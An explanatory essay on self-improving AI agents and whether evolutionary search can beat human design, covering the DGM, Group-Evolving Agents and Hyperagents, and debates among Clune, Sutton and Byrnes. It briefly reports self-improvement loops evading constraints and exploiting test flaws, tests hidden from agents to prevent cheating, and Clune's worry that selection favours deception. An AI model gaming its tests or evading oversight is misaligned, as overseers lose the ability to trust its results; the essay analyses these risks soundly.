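In the DGM, a useful discovery in one branch of the family tree doesn't reach the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by selecting two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from the rest of the archive. Each parent then edits its own code after reading both parents' earlier edits, failed attempts and test results. This provides some of the benefit of crossover without splicing two programs together.

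The best group-evolved agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the DGM that produced the same number of agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the weakest of the top five group-evolved agents also beat the DGM's best on SWE-bench Verified, with 58.3%. Both searches switched to a stronger Claude model partway through, so self-editing doesn't account for all of their gains, and their scores aren't comparable with those in the other papers.

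### Editing the improvement procedure

DGM agents edit their own code, but they cannot change the instructions for proposing improvements. This matters less in programming, where an agent that gets better at its tasks probably also gets better at editing its own code. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its code as a result.

In *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026 and revised in November, Zhang and colleagues put the procedure that proposes and makes changes into the same editable program as the part that does the task. The first version of this procedure had little more to go on than an instruction to modify any part of the code. They tested the system on programming and three other kinds of task:

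- predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers;
- writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot;
- grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a similar gain to the DGM's. The benefit was larger outside programming. The table shows the middle result of five runs on new tasks, where a higher score is better:

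| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0% | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by people for these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time. Hyperagents also did not beat the DGM with rewritten instructions by a statistically significant margin. They did show that a system can find a suitable improvement procedure without people rewriting it for each kind of task.

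In the robot experiment, agents practised writing rewards that made a robot walk forwards. In the final test, they had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. The DGM with rewritten instructions often produced robots that stood tall, which is a local optimum, while the hyperagents nearly always produced robots that jumped.

Another experiment tested whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements in general. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards, froze their improvement procedures, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a mathematics grader. The best graders were 63% accurate, up from 0%. When the runs started with the original agent, or with agents from the DGM with rewritten instructions, accuracy typically stayed at 0%.

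They then transferred the two parts separately. The improvement procedure alone produced a gain of 62 percentage points, while the part that did the earlier tasks produced only 10. The evolved procedures included a record of which changes had worked, as well as written notes for later generations. One note was a warning that the previous edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers.

This is fairly direct evidence that the system improved its ability to improve. But part of the gain again came from learning the answer format, since guessing randomly among the four possible grades would be right about a quarter of the time. The head start also mattered less in longer runs. After 200 iterations with further self-editing, transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

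Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The experiments used fixed sets of tasks and a language model that never changed. To show acceleration, a system would have to make improvements at an increasing rate over many rounds, even as the remaining ones became harder to find.

### What the agents cannot change

These systems differ mainly in how they choose parents and in whether the agents can edit the improvement procedure:

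| System | What agents can edit | How the computer chooses parents |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Tools, prompts and workflow | Own score and number of children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts and workflow | Results of the whole family |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Tools, prompts and workflow | Own score and novelty, in pairs |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the improvement procedure | Own score and number of children |

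In all four, people supply the tests, and the agents cannot alter the language model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues kept the tests out of the hyperagents' reach partly to prevent cheating, but in a preliminary experiment they did let hyperagents change how parents are chosen. No one yet knows whether agents can reliably invent a better selection method than people can.

The fixed language model probably limits how far such a search can go, since better tools can't supply every ability that the model lacks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats retraining the model and editing the program around it as separate routes to self-improvement. Retraining is slower and harder to undo than editing the program, but it can improve performance on many tasks at once.

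A loop could in principle do both, and the DGM's developers suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains their own model. Testing such changes could take a huge amount of compute. If each of the DGM's 80 agents had to train a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the total of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the largest known data centre for about five months. Fine-tuning an existing model or training small ones would take much less compute.

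*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits its own instructions and the code for an optimisation method, then trains a small neural network to control the method. After 100 rounds, the evolved methods beat recent human-designed ones on three types of optimisation problem. But the system did not retrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that wrote all the edits, so the new networks did not make that model a better programmer.

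Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo in June 2026. The laboratory plans to build models to work as agents, use them to automate research, and eventually have them write and test the code for their successors. It hopes to do this with modest computation by learning more from each attempt, as ShinkaEvolve is designed to do.

Sakana reports that its evolutionary loops sometimes "drift off-distribution", moving into situations unlike those in which the system was known to work. It calls this drift, together with the misleading benchmark results and evaded constraints mentioned earlier, the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement. These failures may get worse as the loop improves, because a search that is better at raising its score will also be better at finding flaws in the test.

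## Does evolutionary search beat deliberate design?

The agents that edit their own code still rely on a language model designed by people and trained by gradient descent. Automated search might one day take over that design work. In 2019 Clune thought automated search would probably reach AGI before human designers did, through an AI-generating algorithm that learns its own architecture, learning rules and training tasks. He was very unsure of this, and he expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near and middle term.

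### Why search might win

Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning, especially computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision directly, which did not work well. Next they designed detectors for edges, textures and similar features by hand, and trained a learning algorithm to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train the whole system on examples, and the results were better. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the same way when the thing being designed was a learning system.

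Clune also doubted that people could easily assemble a mind from parts. He listed more than fifty components that a general AI might need, such as ways to store memories, explore and plan, and he called the list very incomplete. Each component comes in several versions, and a version that works well with some components may fail with others. Fifty components with only two versions each already give about 10¹⁵ combinations. The successful combinations he cited had about six to thirteen components. He thought the full assembly might take a very large team many years, like the Apollo programme, whereas research institutions mostly reward small teams for frequent papers.

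Automated search would test combinations without that team, and it can use any amount of computation. Clune wrote that his confidence in automated search would rise greatly if vastly more computation became available overnight. Without that increase, human designers have an advantage because their approach needs much less computation.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton made a broader case for methods that can use growing amounts of computation. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared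 in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton attributed the pattern to computation getting exponentially cheaper while most research treats the available amount as fixed.

But this lesson doesn't favour evolution over gradient descent. The chess program searched through moves, not designs, and Sutton's most recent examples used deep learning, which relies on gradient descent. Both methods can use more computation, so the better one is whichever improves more for the same amount. Evolution is at a disadvantage wherever a gradient is available, because each of its tests returns only a score.

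### Byrnes's objection

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that people will write the learning algorithm of an AGI themselves and use automated search only to tune it. He distinguished an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds, as natural selection found the human brain.

Byrnes preferred a different analogy, in which engineers take the place of evolution. A genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train a network, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and adult thought corresponds to the trained network.

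One of Byrnes's reasons for favoring deliberate design was engineers' record of copying nature. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, built prototypes and fixed what went wrong, rather than breeding one. People had also invented every major learning algorithm he knew of.

He thought automated design suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, can process thousands of pictures a second but has to capture a great many details about shapes and colours. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but rests on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

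Slow tests were another problem. People take years to build a common-sense understanding of the world, and Byrnes expected an early AGI to need at least weeks or months. If each candidate takes a month, the search completes only 120 generations in ten years. Byrnes concluded that it would gain only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a human design but not to invent a new one.

Testing many candidates at once would help more than he allowed. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a limit that would let a thousand candidates per generation supply up to 120,000 bits over the decade, if each had one parent and only the better half bred. But if each candidate needed 10²⁶ FLOP, about the maximum for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the search would take the largest known data centre 600 years.

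Byrnes was also writing before people commonly used language models to write the mutations. These models reduce how much must be found through selection, but only because they draw on human ideas.

Byrnes's last argument was that the finished system would be slow. If the inner algorithm has to sort a list and nobody foresaw this, a neural network may learn to sort by multiplying matrices, whereas a programmer would use a sorting routine that suits the chip. He expected an AGI full of such improvisations to run many orders of magnitude slower than one that people had designed.

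### What his critics replied

One commenter said that Byrnes had ignored Sutton's lesson and the research on evolving learning algorithms. The commenter cited AutoML-Zero and a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues, whose search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects earlier predictions using later ones. Byrnes answered that people had written all the algorithms in Sutton's successful examples. He read Sutton as warning against programming in facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, not against inventing better ways to learn.

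He also calculated that Co-Reyes and colleagues' search had supplied at most 104 bits, enough to pick one formula out of 2 × 10³¹. That formula then went into human-written code, which he guessed would run to many thousands of lines. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a search language that could express existing methods. AutoML-Zero is a better counterexample because its programs began empty, but it produced only small networks for simple tasks.

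Another commenter rejected the comparison with flying machines because machine learning already depends on enormous automated searches. Gradient descent had set the parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could read an article and then answer questions about it. Nobody had written the procedure GPT-3 used to do this, so in a sense the search had already produced a learning algorithm.

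Byrnes didn't think this kind of learning would be enough. He thought a system that builds many new ideas on top of each other has to change its own parameters as it works, just like people change the connections in their brains. A critic suggested that the system could write to an external memory instead.

Later systems at least partly support the critic. The hyperagents improved over many rounds by revising their code and notes while the language model's parameters stayed fixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

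The critics also expected a much smaller loss of speed. One thought it would be well under a factor of ten, because engineers can choose a network whose basic operations suit the hardware. But Byrnes doubted that a network could efficiently do something its designers had never thought of, such as looking ahead through a branching tree of moves. Coding agents can now avoid much of this problem by writing an ordinary program for the task and running it.

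Even a sympathetic critic thought that slow progress in automating the design of learning algorithms had raised the amount of computation likely to be needed. The critic suggested that a fully automated approach might need 10³³ operations rather than 10²⁸, and called this a modest change of view. In practice, it would put the approach out of reach for now, because the largest known data centre could do 10²⁸ operations in about six months but would need about 50,000 years to do 10³³.

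### Does digital evolution have to be slow?

Some people object that natural selection is a poor guide to the speed of evolution in computers. A human generation takes about two decades, and parents can pass genes only to their own children. Software can spread across the world in seconds, and any program can take useful code from any other. Changes to software don't have to be random either, because a program can use what it has learned to write new code.

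Testing usually slows an evolutionary search more than copying does. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If testing the model then takes a month, instant copying would shorten the generation by only 0.03%.

Combining two systems is also harder than copying one. One of Byrnes's critics proposed letting evolution copy pieces of a trained network into its offspring, so each candidate would not have to relearn everything. Byrnes replied that the search would struggle to separate what the network knows from how it learns. Combining candidates is easier in code evolution, because a language model can read two programs and write a third that uses ideas from both.

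Evolutionary search is more plausibly fast for software that spreads through the world by itself, because survival is then the only test and nobody has to calculate a score. But this selection favours software that keeps itself running, whether or not it is intelligent.

### How people made the leading models of 2026

The leading language models go through pretraining and then reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says teaches them to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants, among other things. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in both stages.

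People invented the basic design. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replacing LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, with Transformers in 2017 and 2018 made a huge difference. The advantage grows with the size of the model, so a breeding loop that saved computation by testing only small networks would have underrated the Transformer. But human designers can get stuck too. The same essay describes a mistake about how to scale up training that people corrected only in 2022.

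In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope gives a reason not to evolve whole models. The best known way to use a fixed amount of computation is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Engineers can tune the training process on small models first and then do a single large run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Pope adds that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before, so inheriting the results of earlier training would save less than one might expect. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would use only 11% as much as the newest.

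The shift to reinforcement learning may have sped up AI progress considerably. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup began around April 2024, roughly when companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning and on models that reason before answering. This timing is consistent with the shift causing the speedup but doesn't prove that it did.

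AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

More code doesn't increase progress proportionally. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is only part of the human work, experiments also need computation, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. These estimates may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

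Companies keep many details of their training secret, so evolutionary search may contribute more than outsiders know. Its best-documented contribution is a small one, AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time.

### How fast do human designs improve?

Clune's forecast relied on computation getting cheaper, but algorithms have also become more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that their efficiency increases about sixfold each year. At that rate, reaching a given level of ability takes almost 7,800 times less computation after five years.

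Benchmarks, like fitness functions, can be too hard or too easy to show differences between candidates. Ho and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to place AI systems and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare systems tested on different benchmarks.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier paper led by Ho found a factor of about three a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025 when it includes the training that follows pretraining. These figures measure how much less compute a new model needs to match an older one, which may be easier than reaching a new level of capability.

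Breeding loops therefore have to compete with human designs that keep improving. They also benefit from those improvements, because more efficient training reduces the compute needed to test each candidate. If efficiency rose sixfold a year for four years, the 600-year search described above would then take less than six months, but its target would be a model four years out of date.

### Who designs what?

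Clune insisted that his proposal was not an "evolutionary approach". The outer loop could use gradients or Bayesian optimisation instead of mutation and selection. He also feared that machine-learning researchers would dismiss the idea if they associated it with evolution.

Clune also allowed that human designers might discover that an AGI needs only a few components. If the system learned everything else, he would regard it as closer to his approach than to the manual one. The leading language models partly fit this description. They learned most of their abilities using a fairly simple kind of network, but people chose the network, the training method and many of the rewards. Supporters of either approach can cite these models as evidence, so Clune's forecast is hard to judge.

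The methods overlap. Under strong simplifying assumptions, selecting among very small random changes approximates a gradient step. GRPO combines selection with gradient descent by comparing several answers before it updates the parameters. Engineers who test ten versions of a small network and keep the best are doing a kind of selection by hand.

| System | What people supply | What gradient descent supplies | What selection supplies |
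|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | The simulated world, the rewards and the first self-copying program | Nothing | The logic functions |
| AmoebaNet | The components and the labelled images | The parameters | The arrangement of the components |
| Leading language models | The basic architecture, the training method and many of the rewards | Almost all the parameters | Some settings, often chosen on small models |
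| AlphaEvolve | The starting program and the fitness function | The language model that writes the edits | The choice of which edits to build on |
| Hyperagents | The first agent and the tests | The language model that writes the edits | The agent's code and its improvement procedure |

Selection contributes most when testing each candidate takes little compute. Avida could test millions of programs in a run, so random changes were enough. A full training run for a leading language model is so expensive that nearly all the improvement has to come from human design and gradient descent.

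### Would anyone understand the result?

Clune considered his proposal more dangerous than ordinary AI research, partly because success might come suddenly. A search could produce little of interest for years until somebody added a missing ingredient or enough computation, and the researchers might learn what they had made only afterwards. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first.

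He also worried that if programs had to compete as animals do, selection might favour violence and deception because they helped programs survive. Developers might use this kind of competition anyway if they thought it was the fastest method.

Finally, people who build a machine piece by piece learn something about what each piece does, whereas a search may produce an enormous black box. Clune conceded that this difference might not matter much, because researchers already found neural networks trained by gradient descent very hard to understand, and larger ones might be so opaque that a little more opacity would make no difference. Byrnes said he had no idea which approach would make it easier to develop a safe AGI.

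How well people can understand a system depends more on what the search changes than on how it chooses between candidates. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to computers is a four-term formula that an engineer can check. The billions of parameters in a language model are equally unreadable whether gradient descent or evolution strategies set them.

The two approaches differ more clearly in how much control people have. In ordinary training, people choose the data and most of the rewards, even if they can't interpret the finished network. An open-ended search also generates its own tasks and rewards, so people have less influence over what it selects for.

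Human design could lose this advantage as AI systems take over more of the work. If AI systems did most of the designing and nobody followed their reasoning, a designed system might be as hard to understand as an evolved one. Kaplan argues that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee their actions, and how companies allocate their computing power.

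Clune raised an ethical concern that applies especially to evolutionary search. Natural selection produced human intelligence through an immense amount of animal suffering. He thought sufficiently complex artificial agents might also feel pain, and asked whether it would be right to run a search that made them suffer, even if their suffering helped it succeed. A search that discards millions of candidates for each one it keeps would multiply any such harm.
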